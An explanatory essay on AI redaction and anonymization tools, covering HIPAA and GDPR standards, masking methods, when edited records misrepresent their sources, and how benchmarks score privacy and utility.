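# When redaction and anonymization by AI systems become misrepresentation

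## How redaction and anonymization change a record

Redaction means removing or covering parts of a document before other people see it. Hospitals redact medical notes before researchers use them, courts redact judgments before publishing them, and government agencies redact files before releasing them to the public. The usual reason is privacy. The original document, or source, contains details about patients, witnesses or employees, but much of the rest is useful to people who don't need to know who those individuals are.

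De-identification, the usual word in medicine, means removing or changing details that could identify a person. Anonymization is de-identification thorough enough that nobody can reasonably identify the person any longer. Sanitization is broader and covers any rewriting that hides sensitive content, such as a trade secret, whether or not the content identifies someone; *LLMs as Linguistic Chameleons* (2026) draws the same distinction. All three produce a text that differs from the source. Often the difference does not matter, but sometimes it changes what the reader believes about the patient, the case or the data. Whether it does depends a good deal on how the editing works.

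### Who uses AI for this work

Software now does much of the editing. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (Deußer, Sparrenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes one automated system that de-identified more than a billion clinical notes. Courts in EU member states have adopted algorithms to anonymize their decisions, and developers in Finland built a tool, ANOPPI, that proposes edits to legal texts for a person to review. Other teams have automated the anonymization of California parole hearing transcripts and of law enforcement documents, where the aim was to black out less text as well as to reduce labor. A call-center system called Trustera removes personal details from live calls so that the human agent never hears them. Education researchers use similar methods to remove personal details from student forum posts. Some of these systems are research prototypes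 that are not in routine use.

More recently, people and companies have begun redacting and anonymizing text before using it to train or prompt an AI model. *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a test of anonymization tools, gives two reasons for doing this: language models can memorize and reproduce parts of their training text, and material in a user's prompt can leak. Common tools include Microsoft's Presidio and Anthropic's PII Purifier, a ready-made prompt that instructs a language model to mask personally identifiable information. OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model for the same purpose, on April 22, 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026). Privacy Filter runs on the user's own machine, so the unedited text doesn't have to be sent elsewhere.

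### Direct identifiers and quasi-identifiers

A direct identifier, such as a full name, patient number or email address, identifies a person by itself, while a quasi-identifier, such as age, job or town, does so only in combination with others. One example, from the European Data Protection Board's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), is a street where many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one person in a black suit is walking a dog. Neither description is enough to identify that person, but the two together are.

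Krčo and colleagues cite a 2000 calculation by the privacy researcher Latanya Sweeney that the combination of zip code, date of birth and gender is unique for 87% of Americans. Rare values also make a person easier to identify than common ones do. A 30-year-old female chief executive, for example, is easier to find than a 50-year-old male one because fewer chief executives fit that description.

Consider an invented sentence from a clinic letter:

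> Dr Anna Parkinson told the patient, a 34-year-old nurse at St Mary's, that she did not have Parkinson's disease.

The doctor's name is a direct identifier of the doctor. The patient is not named, but her age, job and workplace are quasi-identifiers, and a colleague at St Mary's could probably work out who she is. The word "Parkinson" appears twice, first as a surname and then in a diagnosis.

### Two legal standards

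US rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) give hospitals and other organizations two routes to de-identification. On one, a statistical expert determines that the risk of identification is very small and documents the analysis. The other, known as Safe Harbor, is a checklist. The regulation, in eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, requires the removal of 18 kinds of identifier:

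- names;
- places smaller than a state;
- all parts of dates except the year, and ages over 89;
- telephone numbers, fax numbers and email addresses;
- Social Security, medical record, health plan, account, and certificate or license numbers;
- vehicle identifiers and device identifiers;
- web addresses and IP addresses;
- biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints and voice prints;
- full-face photographs;
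- any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code.

The first three digits of a zip code may stay if the area they cover has more than 20,000 people, and ages over 89 may become a single category of "90 or older". The list applies to the patient and the patient's relatives, employers and household members. The organization must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify the patient.

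The checklist requires removing "St Mary's" from the clinic letter because it names the patient's employer, but "34" and "nurse" can ordinarily stay. It does not require removing the doctor's name, because she is not the patient or the patient's relative, employer or household member, though many tools mask every name they find. The regulation specifies what to take out but not what, if anything, to put in its place. TechTarget's *De-Identification of PHI According to the HIPAA Privacy Rule* quotes the US health department's acknowledgment that de-identification "leads to information loss" and may make the result less useful.

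The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has no such checklist. It covers pseudonymized data but not anonymous data. In everyday use, pseudonymization means replacing identifying details with codes or invented substitutes. The legal definition, which Korff quotes in a handbook for data protection officers, is narrower. It must be impossible to attribute the data to a specific person without additional information, usually called the key, which the organization must store separately and protect. The law's preamble, reprinted in ISW Legal's *Recital 26*, treats such data as information on an identifiable person, since someone with the key can reverse the process.

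Data can be anonymous even if the chance of identification is not zero, but that chance must be insignificant in practice. The EDPB guidelines propose three tests: whether anyone can isolate one individual's record, link it to other data about the same individual, or infer further facts from it. If the answer to all three is no, the data count as anonymous; otherwise they need further analysis. The same data can be personal for one holder and anonymous for another, a point the guidelines take from the EU Court of Justice's ruling in *EDPS v SRB*. Suppose a hospital sends extracts from patient records to an independent research institute. The extracts remain personal data for the hospital, which can still tell whose records they are, but they are anonymous for the institute if it has no realistic means of finding out.

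The two systems can therefore classify the same file differently. HIPAA lets a hospital attach a code to each de-identified record so that it can trace the patient later, as long as the code is not derived from information about the patient and the hospital does not disclose how the tracing works. Under European law, a hospital that kept the means of tracing its patients would be holding personal data. European law also protects the doctor in the example, because she is an identifiable person too.

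The EU's definition of personal data may still change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed narrowing it as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that member states agreed in October 2026 to keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymization. The European Parliament had not yet settled its own position.

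The HIPAA checklist and the EDPB's three tests both concern whether a recipient can find out who someone is. Neither requires the edited text to remain true to the source.

### Finding the details, then changing them

An automated system typically finds the sensitive spans of text and then transforms them. To find these spans, older tools rely on rules for fixed formats such as phone numbers, lists of known names, and named entity recognition, in which a trained model labels the people, places and organizations in a text.

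OpenAI's Privacy Filter is a recent example of the labeling approach. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and labels them all in a single pass. The labels cover eight categories, including private persons, addresses, dates and account numbers, and indicate whether a token begins a span, continues it, ends it, forms a span alone or lies outside any span. A search procedure then picks the best consistent sequence of labels, so that a span cannot, for instance, end before it begins. Because the model uses the surrounding words, it may be able to tell Parkinson the doctor from Parkinson's the disease, which a tool that only searches for a surname cannot do.

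Tools do not reliably find the sensitive details in a text. Researchers usually score them by precision, the share of marked spans that were sensitive, and recall, the share of sensitive spans that the tool marked. Krčo and colleagues measured what a determined reader could still work out after the tools had edited a text. They generated medical conversations, chatbot exchanges and meeting transcripts about invented people whose details followed US census data. They ran 12 tools over the texts, then used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model since superseded, to guess the hidden details. A person counted as re-identified if the model recovered a direct identifier, or if the details it recovered fitted fewer than about five people in the country. Averaged over the tools, this happened for 44% of texts with details in standard form and 69% of texts with unusual spellings or formats. Where the texts only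 implied the details, the rate was 28%, compared with 32% without any editing.

Those last two figures help explain why developers have turned to language models that can reword a whole passage. Masking works on words that carry an identifying detail, but an implied detail may not be in any particular word. In a method by Robin Staab and colleagues, a model guesses personal attributes from the text and the system rewrites the text in response, over several rounds. When Krčo and colleagues gave this system the exact list of attributes to hide, the re-identification rate for implied details fell to 18%; it was 26% with a generic list.

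Rewriting affects the whole document, whereas a span editor changes only the text it has marked and copies the rest character for character. It can therefore produce an exact list of its edits. In OpenAI's example of a short business email, Privacy Filter replaces the names, phone number and email address with category labels. It also masks a product launch date as a private date and labels a project file's reference number as an account number, but leaves the rest of the wording unchanged.

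A language model that regenerates a record produces a new document one token at a time from the source and an instruction. It can change any word, including a dose, a date or a "not" that it was supposed to leave alone. The changes are not always large. In the *RAT-Bench* tests, GPT-4.1, working from Anthropic's prompt, removed identifying details fairly precisely and left most of the surrounding wording intact. But one altered word can reverse a diagnosis while barely changing a score for overall overlap with the source.

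Using a language model does not by itself determine the kind of editing. Deußer and colleagues describe a system in which a language model suggests truthful replacements only for the marked spans. The system then simulates attacks on these replacements and keeps the most informative one that resists them.

### Six operations

Suppression deletes or masks a detail without adding anything informative. Generalization replaces the detail with a broader term, such as "a city in England" for "Leeds". A surrogate is an invented but realistic detail that replaces the real one. The same person should have the same false name throughout a document, so PSILENCE, a tool for international arbitration papers, works out which expressions refer to the same party before it replaces them.

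Suppose the finding step has marked four spans in the clinic letter: the doctor's name, the age, the hospital, and the word "Parkinson's" in "Parkinson's disease". The three operations could then produce these outputs.

| Operation | Output |
|---|---|
| Suppression | Dr [REDACTED] told the patient, a [REDACTED]-year-old nurse at [REDACTED], that she did not have [REDACTED] disease. |
| Generalization | A doctor told the patient, a nurse in her thirties at a hospital, that she did not have a neurological disease. |
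| Surrogates | Dr Helen Marsh told the patient, a 37-year-old nurse at St Luke's, that she did not have Marsh's disease. |

Added noise is a random change to a value. In a table, an age of 34 might become 36. In a medical record, software might move all of a patient's dates by the same random number of days. Software can also add noise to text by replacing a word with one of similar meaning, chosen partly by chance. Some methods of adding noise come with a formal guarantee, called differential privacy, that the output would be almost equally likely whether or not the data included any one person. This guarantee is hard to combine with readable prose, and Deußer and colleagues note that text rewritten under it can be unnatural or lose much of its usefulness.

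In free rewriting, a language model chooses the wording and may paraphrase the source, summarize it, or alter particular facts. IncogniText, one system of this type, replaces private attributes with plausible false ones so that anyone trying to profile the author will guess wrong.

Synthetic records go furthest from the source. A model learns the statistical patterns in a collection of real records and generates new ones meant to resemble the collection without describing any actual person in it. Research covered in the survey by Deußer and colleagues found that synthetic clinical notes can be as useful as real notes for some purposes, but that the most faithful ones can carry similar privacy risks.

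## When an edited record misrepresents its source

An edited record misrepresents its source when it leads a reasonable reader, given what the editor has told them about the editing, to a belief the source does not support. For example, a reader of the surrogate version of the clinic letter would believe that the doctor had ruled out "Marsh's disease", a condition the original never mentioned. Fidelity is the degree to which the conclusions readers draw from the edited record match those the source supports.

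### The parts of the definition

The definition refers to a reasonable reader, meaning a competent member of the record's expected audience who reads it for its usual purpose. For hospital notes that reader may be a medical researcher, and for a published judgment a lawyer or a journalist. Actual readers vary too much to serve as the standard, because a careless one can misread an accurate record and a very suspicious one may believe nothing in an edited record.

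The same words can mislead one audience and not another. Saul (2021), in *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood*, imagines a public health official who truthfully announces that confirmed COVID-19 rates are falling but doesn't mention a shortage of tests. An epidemiologist who knew of the shortage would allow for it, but many members of the public would conclude that infections were falling. An editor likewise has to consider who will read the record. The word "reasonable" leaves room for argument in close cases, but without it an editor would be responsible for every odd conclusion that anyone drew.

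Readers can form different beliefs from the same edited text depending on whether a notice explains the edits. The surrogate letter describes "a 37-year-old nurse at St Luke's", although the patient was 34 and worked at St Mary's. A reasonable reader will believe that the patient was 37 unless a notice explains that ages and workplaces are invented. The notice has to specify which kinds of details were changed, because a reader warned only that "some details may differ from the original" can't tell whether to doubt the age or the diagnosis. Calling the false age "disclosure management" would not change what an uninformed reader believed.

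The remaining part of the definition compares an edited record with its source, not with the facts. Suppose a nurse mistakenly wrote that a patient was allergic to penicillin. An edited record that keeps the mistake is faithful to the source. If a language model silently drops the allergy because other notes show the patient taking penicillin safely, the record may be closer to the truth about the patient, but it misrepresents what the nurse wrote. Someone investigating why the doctors had avoided penicillin would get the wrong answer. Readers often want a record as evidence of what somebody said or knew at the time, and the editing software usually has only the source to work from.

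Philosophers draw a similar distinction when they define lying. James Mahon's article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), recounts a story by Jean-Paul Sartre in which a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in a cemetery. The prisoner thinks this is false, but the comrade happens to be there. Under the traditional definition he still lied, because that definition depends on what he believed, not on where the comrade was.

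A source can also support a conclusion without stating it. If a patient reported chest pain on three visits and the edited notes keep only one of those reports, each remaining sentence is accurate, but a reader will think the pain was a single episode. Changing "suspected" to "confirmed" also misrepresents the source, which supported only a suspicion, even if the diagnosis later turns out to be right.

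### Withholding, lying and deception

Misrepresentation gives readers a false belief instead of leaving them without one, as withholding does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article distinguishes not knowing that Tallinn is the capital of Estonia from thinking that Riga is. Similarly, a reader who sees a black bar over a diagnosis doesn't know what it was, but a reader who sees a substituted diagnosis is mistaken about it. Withholding can still be wrong. Over-redaction, the removal of material that did not need protection, deprives readers of information they may have a right to, but it does not necessarily mislead them.

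Lying is a narrower idea than misrepresentation. On the traditional definition, a person lies by making a statement to someone else that they believe is false, intending the other person to believe it. Because this definition requires a statement, Mahon concludes that there are no lies of omission. He also reports that others count withholding information with intent to deceive as lying. Under either definition, an edited record will seldom be a lie, because the person who releases it may not know that the software changed anything important.

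A person can also mislead without saying anything false. Saul's *Lying, Misleading, and What is Said* (2012) distinguishes lying from misleading by what a speaker says, as opposed to what the speaker conveys. One of her examples is Bill Clinton's statement about Monica Lewinsky, "There is no improper relationship". If the relationship had already ended, the present-tense sentence was strictly true, but it conveyed that there had never been one.

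US law sometimes makes the same distinction. Patrick Thompson, a former Chicago alderman, took out three loans totaling $219,000 from a bank that later failed. He told the people collecting the debt that he had borrowed $110,000, the amount of the first loan. A jury convicted him under a statute on false statements. Howe reports in *Court rules for former Chicago alderman on "false statement" charges* that in March 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously threw out the appeals court ruling upholding the conviction, because the statute covers false statements but not true ones that mislead. The Court left the lower courts to decide whether Thompson's statements were false.

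An editor could produce the same effect by deleting two of the three loans from Thompson's bank file. The remaining entry would be accurate, but a reader would conclude that he had borrowed $110,000 in total. An edited record can therefore misrepresent its source even if every word left in it came from that source.

Saul also argues that misleading people is not generally morally better than lying to them. The philosopher Jonathan Adler draws an opposing view from Kant, that listeners share responsibility for a false belief they had to infer. Saul answers that a mugger is equally to blame whether the victim stays in safe areas or wanders through dangerous ones with a bulging wallet on display. A review of Saul's *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that the comparison is imperfect, because a misled listener has to form the false belief, while a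 mugging victim need not do anything. The objection may have some force in conversation, where a listener can ask a follow-up question, but it has less for a reader of an edited record, who usually cannot see the source and has nobody to ask.

Deception is the hardest of these terms to place because philosophers disagree about whether it has to be intentional. Many hold that it does, and use "mislead" for causing a false belief, intentionally or not. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan define deception much more broadly in a 1977 article that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses at length. They hold that a person can deceive unintentionally, by acting or by failing to act, and can do so by giving someone a false belief (positive deception) or by depriving them of a true one (negative deception). Their scheme gives four ways in which editing a medical letter could deceive its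 reader.

| | The reader has a false belief | The reader lacks a true belief |
|---|---|---|
| By acting | The editor replaces "benign" with "malignant". | The editor blacks out the diagnosis. |
| By failing to act | The editor lets the reader take a shortened letter for the whole. | The editor doesn't mention that a second letter exists. |

If all four are deception, then every effective redaction deceives, including the removal of a rape victim's name from a court judgment, and the word can't be used to separate legitimate editing from illegitimate editing. Mahon reports the objection that keeping someone "in the dark" isn't deception, since the person acquires no false belief. Chisholm and Feehan themselves acknowledge that Augustine and Aquinas did not call hiding the truth deception.

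The definition of misrepresentation covers only the middle column of the table. It follows Chisholm and Feehan in requiring neither an intention nor a positive act, and in counting a false belief that someone would otherwise have given up. If a doctor already thinks a drug is safe, and an edited trial report lists its minor side effects but not the fatal one, the doctor keeps that belief because of the edit.

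Whether an edit deletes information or invents it is a poor guide to whether the edit misrepresents its source. The National Academies' *In the Mind's Eye* (1991) distinguishes dissimulation, which is hiding information, from simulation, which is putting out wrong information, and notes that people tend to attach more moral significance to deceptions by commission than by omission. On that intuition, an invented surname looks worse than a deletion, even when the surname misleads nobody about anything important and the deletion leaves every reader with a false belief.

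### Half-truths

A half-truth is a true statement that leaves out something that would change how people understand it. The leading recent discussion is in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), a U.S. Supreme Court case about securities fraud.

A Macquarie subsidiary stored bulk liquids, including No. 6 fuel oil, which typically contains close to 3% sulfur. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a rule capping the sulfur in shipping fuel at 0.5% by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the rule in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for No. 6 fuel oil was declining, and its share price fell about 41%. Moab, an investor, sued, arguing that Macquarie had violated Item 303, a regulation that requires companies to describe known trends likely to affect their revenue.

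The Court had to decide whether that violation could support a private lawsuit under Rule 10b-5(b), an antifraud rule, even if it did not make any of the company's statements misleading. The rule forbids untrue statements of material fact and the omission of material facts necessary to keep the "statements made" from being misleading. The Court held unanimously that the rule covers half-truths but not pure omissions, in which a speaker says nothing in circumstances that give the silence no particular meaning. To illustrate the difference, the Court compared a child who doesn't tell his parents that he ate a whole cake with a child who tells them he had dessert. It also repeated an older example of a half-truth from contract law, in which a seller reveals that there may be two new roads near a property but not that a third might run through the middle of it.

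The distinction carries over to redaction fairly well. An agency that refuses to release a building inspection report makes a pure omission, and the public learns nothing about the building. If it releases the sentence "We found no defects on floors one to three" but silently deletes "We found serious cracking on floor four", the deletion turns a true statement into a half-truth, and readers will probably conclude that the building is sound.

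Withholding the whole report might still be unlawful under a freedom-of-information statute, but a duty to disclose is separate from the rule against misleading statements. Securities law makes the same distinction. Congress used a separate provision to make companies liable for pure omissions from registration statements.

Silence can convey meaning. Mahon's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article describes a California case, *People v. Meza* (1987), in which a prospective juror stayed silent and did not raise his hand when questioned. The court treated this as a negative answer, and he was found guilty of perjury. An unmarked deletion can work similarly. When readers expect an editor to mark every cut, a page with no marked cuts amounts to a claim that the editor cut nothing.

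Moab also argued that reasonable investors know Item 303 requires companies to disclose all their known trends. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument because it would have removed the words "statements made" from the rule. That reason concerns the wording of one regulation and does not show that investors would have drawn no conclusion from the silence. The Court also declined to say exactly when a statement becomes misleading as a half-truth. *Macquarie* therefore explains what kind of omission to look for in an edited record, but what a reasonable reader would believe still has to be decided case by case.

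### Whether a marked gap can misrepresent

Three arguments would limit the charge of misrepresentation or dispose of it altogether. One of them concerns redactions that readers can see:

1. A record misrepresents its source only if it leads a reasonable reader to a belief the source does not support.
2. A marked gap shows the reader that something is missing at that point.
3. A reader who knows that something is missing draws no conclusion that depends on it.
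4. Therefore a marked gap cannot misrepresent the source.

Readers may draw conclusions from a redaction. In *Gray v. Maryland*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1998, Anthony Bell had confessed to the police that he, Kevin Gray and a third man took part in a fatal beating. Maryland tried Bell and Gray together. The detective who read Bell's confession to the jury said "deleted" or "deletion" in place of the other two names, and the written copy had blank spaces. The judge told the jurors to use the confession only against Bell, and they convicted both men.

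In *Gray v. Maryland*, five of the nine justices held that a confession with such obvious gaps was close enough to an unredacted one that the same constitutional protection applied. The majority reasoned that a juror wondering whom the blank referred to need only look up at the other defendant, and that the blank might even draw special attention to the missing name. Scalia (1998) replied in dissent that the law almost always assumes that jurors follow their instructions. But he described that rule as pragmatic, based less on certainty that the assumption is true than on the need for a workable system. His reply therefore does little to support the claim that readers do not try to fill in a gap.

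*Gray* is an awkward example of misrepresentation because jurors who filled the blank with Gray's name were right about what Bell had said. The redaction failed to hide the name, but it did not mislead them about the source. The majority accepted that the reference may be less clear when a confession has several blanks and the trial indicates that more people took part than the confession named. A juror in such a case could attach the accusation to the wrong person, and the redaction would then have misrepresented the confession.

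*Classified or Coverup?* (Nyhan, Dickinson and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment that gives more direct evidence of how readers respond to black bars. The 2,524 participants, recruited online, read about TWA Flight 800, which exploded off New York in 1996. Official accounts attribute the crash to a fuel tank explosion, while a conspiracy theory blames a US Navy missile. Some participants then read three government documents supporting the official account. Others read the same documents with black boxes added over blank space, which looked like redactions but covered no words. A control group read recipes.

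Participants then rated several claims about the crash. The researchers classed people as conspiracy adherents if their average answer was above the midpoint of the scale. Of those who read the clean documents, 18% were adherents, compared with 24% of those who saw the boxes, although both groups read the same words. Both groups spent almost the same time reading, so inattention is an unlikely explanation. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers explained that the redactions were made to protect aviation safety and national security. Conspiracy beliefs were again higher among people who saw the boxes.

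These results show that marks on a page can affect what people believe even when nothing is missing, but they are weaker evidence that marked gaps misrepresent a source. Conspiracy adherents made up 24% of those who saw the boxes and 26% of the control group, which is not a significant difference. The boxes seem to have stopped the documents from changing people's minds, with little sign that they gave people a belief they would not otherwise have held. About three-quarters of those who saw the boxes were not adherents, so it is also hard to say that the boxes would lead a *reasonable* reader to believe in a cover-up.

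A made-up sentence is a better counterexample. Suppose the source reads "The consultant never recommended surgery", and a faulty tool masks the word "never":

> The consultant [REDACTED] recommended surgery.

A notice at the top of the record explains that black bars cover names. Any reasonable reader will therefore assume the bar covers the consultant's name and conclude that the consultant recommended surgery. This reverses the meaning of the source, even though the reader can see that something was removed.

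A marked gap usually does not misrepresent its source if readers can tell what kind of material is missing and the surrounding words keep their meaning without it. When the clinic letter reads "She did not have [REDACTED] disease", for example, the reader knows that the doctor ruled out some disease and has no particular reason to guess which.

### Whether software can misrepresent without intent

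A second argument concerns the software's state of mind:

1. To misrepresent something is to deceive someone about it.
2. Deceiving someone requires an intention to do so.
3. Editing software has no intentions.
4. Therefore editing software cannot misrepresent anything.

Misrepresentation, as defined above, is a property of a record, but the argument treats it as an act, like deception. The argument therefore fails even if no software has intentions, which people might dispute, particularly for language models. One can find misrepresentation by comparing the source, the edited text and whatever the editor told readers, without knowing what the editor wanted. If a "not" has disappeared, the edited sentence contradicts the original whether a spiteful clerk or a faulty program removed it.

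Contract law has long used "misrepresentation" in a similar way. LibreTexts' *Misrepresentation*, part of a business law textbook, defines it as a statement of fact that is not consistent with the truth. It is fraudulent if intentional, and otherwise negligent or innocent. In an innocent misrepresentation, the speaker believes what they say. Raritan Valley Community College's *Real Assent* explains that an innocent misrepresentation typically does not lead to damages but can still make the contract voidable, meaning the other party may get out of it. An older treatise, Page's *The Law Of Contracts*, records that most jurisdictions did not allow an action for deceit over an innocent misrepresentation. Courts could thus find that a statement was a misrepresentation but refuse the remedy that depended on a guilty mind.

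The legal idea differs from the one used here in two ways. Contract law compares a statement with the truth, whereas an edited record has to match its source. Even an innocent misrepresentation in contract law also comes from a person who believes something, while software may believe nothing. This second difference doesn't affect the analogy, which is meant to show only that a statement can be a misrepresentation without an intention to deceive, not that software is a kind of speaker.

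Intent and care still matter for deciding whom to blame. Saul uses the term "negligent misleading" for cases where someone makes a claim that is likely to mislead people and doesn't take enough care to avoid this. A hospital that releases thousands of machine-edited notes without checking a sample could fit this description. She also has a category for careful speakers whose words other people misuse. In her example, the health official does explain the test shortage, but someone edits the explanation out before the interview goes viral. A doctor who wrote an accurate note is in the same position if a program later removes the qualification. The doctor has done nothing wrong, and responsibility falls on whoever chose, configured or failed to check the program. Someone who deliberately uses the software to make a damaging report look harmless is deceiving the readers.

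### Whether every edit misrepresents

The remaining argument accepts that edited records can misrepresent but holds that the charge is empty:

1. Every redaction or anonymization leaves out or alters something in the source.
2. A record that leaves out or alters something does not fully represent its source.
3. A record that does not fully represent its source misrepresents it.
4. Therefore every edited record misrepresents its source, and the charge cannot separate good editing from bad.

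An edited record can be incomplete without misrepresenting its source. An abstract leaves out most of a scientific paper and can still describe it accurately. Similarly, the U.S. Supreme Court repeated in *Macquarie* that the securities antifraud rule creates no duty to disclose all material information. An edited record misrepresents its source when the missing information would change what the reader takes from the statements that remain.

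Whether an edited record misrepresents its source depends on what the reader is using it for. A medical researcher studying drug reactions needs the dose, timing and symptoms, but usually not the name of the clinic. An auditor checking whether clinics follow prescribing rules does need the name. So the "belief" in the definition should be one that matters to the reader's purpose. Otherwise, the definition would count a changed house number as a misrepresentation in a paper about eczema. The word "material" in securities law similarly excludes trivial omissions.

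Editors do not know every purpose a record will serve, because researchers reuse data for projects that nobody imagined when a hospital released it. An editor can reasonably be expected to consider only the purposes stated at the time of release and those that are easy to foresee. For other uses, whether the record misleads depends largely on what the notice said. If the notice explained that all the towns are invented, a later researcher knows not to map them.

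People can disagree about which uses an editor should have foreseen, so a charge of misrepresentation remains somewhat vague, though still meaningful. Anyone who calls an edited record faithful therefore has to state, or at least assume, which uses it is faithful enough for.

### Five test cases

The following examples are invented. In each of them the reader sees only the edited version and any marks visible in it.

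| Case | Source | Edited record |
|---|---|---|
| Name in an incident report | Nurse Karen Whitlock found the patient on the floor. | Nurse [REDACTED] found the patient on the floor. |
| Scan result | The scan did not show a tumor. | The scan did show a tumor. |
| Home town in a report on a drug reaction | A man from Hull developed a rash after taking the drug. | A man from Derby developed a rash after taking the drug. |
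| Home town in a study of local disease | A man from Hull developed the lung disease. | A man from Derby developed the lung disease. |
| Harassment complaint | He put his hand on my thigh and said I would lose my shifts if I told anyone. | He acted unprofessionally and made a comment about my shifts. |

Blacking out the nurse's name only withholds information. Readers learn that a nurse found the patient and can see that the name is missing. But in a longer report, where one nurse prepared a dose and another gave it, identical black bars might lead readers to think that a single nurse did both. That mistake could matter to an inquiry into an overdose. Labels such as "Nurse A" and "Nurse B" would prevent it without naming anyone.

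Deleting the "not" from the scan result is the clearest misrepresentation of the five. It reverses the finding about the tumor without leaving any mark to alert the reader. A general notice that the hospital had altered details to protect privacy would not help, because readers would expect such changes to affect names and addresses and would have no reason to doubt the finding.

The man from Hull is a closer case. A reader of the drug report who remembers the town will believe he came from Derby, which the source does not support. That makes the edit a misrepresentation if every unsupported belief counts, but not if we count only beliefs that bear on the reader's purpose and the drug reaction has nothing to do with where people live. A doctor would then draw the same conclusions from either version. It would still be better to tell readers that the town was changed, because the editor may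 be wrong about what is relevant; a rash that looks like a drug reaction could come from something in the local water.

In a study of local disease, the same edit does misrepresent the source. The researchers want to know whether the lung disease is more common in some towns than others, and the edit moves a case from Hull to Derby. A few such changes could hide a real cluster or create a false one. If the editor had disclosed that the towns were invented, the researchers could not have used the records for this study, but they would not have been misled.

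The harassment complaint is the hardest to judge because the edited sentence is arguably true. Touching a colleague's thigh is unprofessional, and a threat about her shifts is a comment about them. But a manager who reads the edited complaint will probably picture rudeness and decide to speak to the man informally, whereas the source alleges unwanted touching and a threat of retaliation. The edited record therefore misrepresents the complaint without stating anything false.

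Anonymity does not justify the softer wording. The details of an incident sometimes identify a complainant, for instance if only one person works the shift she describes, but nothing in the sentence about the hand and the threat identifies her by itself. Even if it did in context, the editor could have written "The complaint alleges unwanted touching and a threat about work", which is as general as the softer wording but keeps the seriousness of the allegation. If that would also identify her, the editor can withhold the passage openly, and the manager will know to ask for more before deciding that the matter is minor.

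## How researchers measure privacy and fidelity

Judging the five test cases requires reading each source beside its edited version and considering who will use the record. Nobody can do that for every document a tool processes, so researchers rely on scores. Privacy scores measure how well the editing hides people, and utility scores measure how useful the edited text remains. Utility is the closest thing to fidelity that most studies measure, but the two differ because an edited note can read well, stay on topic and share nearly all its words with the source while supporting the opposite conclusion.

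### Precision and recall

Many evaluations start with documents in which people have marked the details that a tool should hide. Researchers then compare the tool's masks with those marks and calculate its recall (the share of marked details that it masked) and its precision (the share of its masks that cover marked details).

Suppose the annotators decide that the doctor's name, the age and the hospital in the clinic letter need masking. Tool A masks all three, but also masks "Parkinson's" in the diagnosis. Its recall is 3/3, or 100%, and its precision is 3/4, or 75%. Tool B masks only the name and the age, so it misses the hospital. Its recall is 2/3, or 67%, and its precision is 2/2, or 100%.

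Most researchers would prefer Tool A. Pilán, Lison and colleagues (2022), in *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)*, call recall "the most decisive metric" for approaches that put privacy first. A tool that misses a name, or a workplace that gives a patient away, may have exposed someone, and nobody can undo that once other people have copies. When a tool removes a word needlessly, researchers usually assume that the reader has only lost a little information. Some build this preference into a single number, the F2 score, which gives recall double weight:

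F2 = 5 × precision × recall ÷ (4 × precision + recall)

Tool A scores 0.94 and Tool B scores 0.71.

This ranking makes sense for privacy, but precision is a poor measure of the damage wrong masks cause. Tool A masked the name of the disease, but its precision would still be 75% if it had masked "told" instead. Grötzner and Tippe give an example from Microsoft's Presidio in *Operationalizing the Motivated Intruder*. A user asked whether Russians, Siberians and other Eastern Europeans fled to Northern Siberia when the Mongols invaded. Presidio masked all three peoples and the destination, which made the question unanswerable.

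Precision and recall also measure only how well a tool finds the details it should replace. The scores are the same whether it replaces each detail with a black bar, a broader term or a false name.

### The Text Anonymization Benchmark

Earlier test collections came mostly from medicine, where notes contain a fairly narrow range of identifiers. Pilán and colleagues instead used 1,268 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, which describe people's jobs, families and histories at length. They also designed separate scores for privacy and utility.

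For each case, the annotators had the name of a person to protect. They decided whether each name, date, organization or similar detail was a direct identifier, a quasi-identifier that needed masking, or safe to leave. Of 155,006 mentions, they classed 4% as direct identifiers and 63% as quasi-identifiers, and left the rest visible. A tool that masks every date and organization therefore removes many details that didn't need masking.

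The annotators did not always agree. They masked 68% of the details on average, with a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points between annotators. Pilán and colleagues kept each annotator's version instead of merging them because there can be more than one good way to protect someone. For example, hiding either the person's job or their town may be enough.

The benchmark has one recall score for direct identifiers and another for quasi-identifiers. Both give credit for a detail only if the tool masks every mention of it. A tool that masks three of a name's four occurrences gets no credit for that name, since the fourth still reveals it. The utility score is a weighted form of precision that penalizes needless masks more heavily when the hidden word carried more information. The language model BERT estimates the word's probability *p* from the rest of the document, and the weight is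 −log *p*, so less predictable words have higher weights.

The results on the test cases show why separate scores are useful.

| Tool | Direct identifiers fully masked | Quasi-identifiers fully masked | Weighted precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| General named entity recognition model | 94% | 87% | 0.52 |
| Presidio, default settings | 46% | 76% | 0.79 |
| Longformer, a language model trained on the benchmark | 100% | 92% | 0.85 |

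Presidio missed all the court's case numbers, each of which directly identifies the applicant. Its ordinary recall of 71% doesn't show this failure, because that measure combines direct identifiers with quasi-identifiers, which are much more common. The general model caught nearly all the identifiers, but more than half of what it masked could have been left in.

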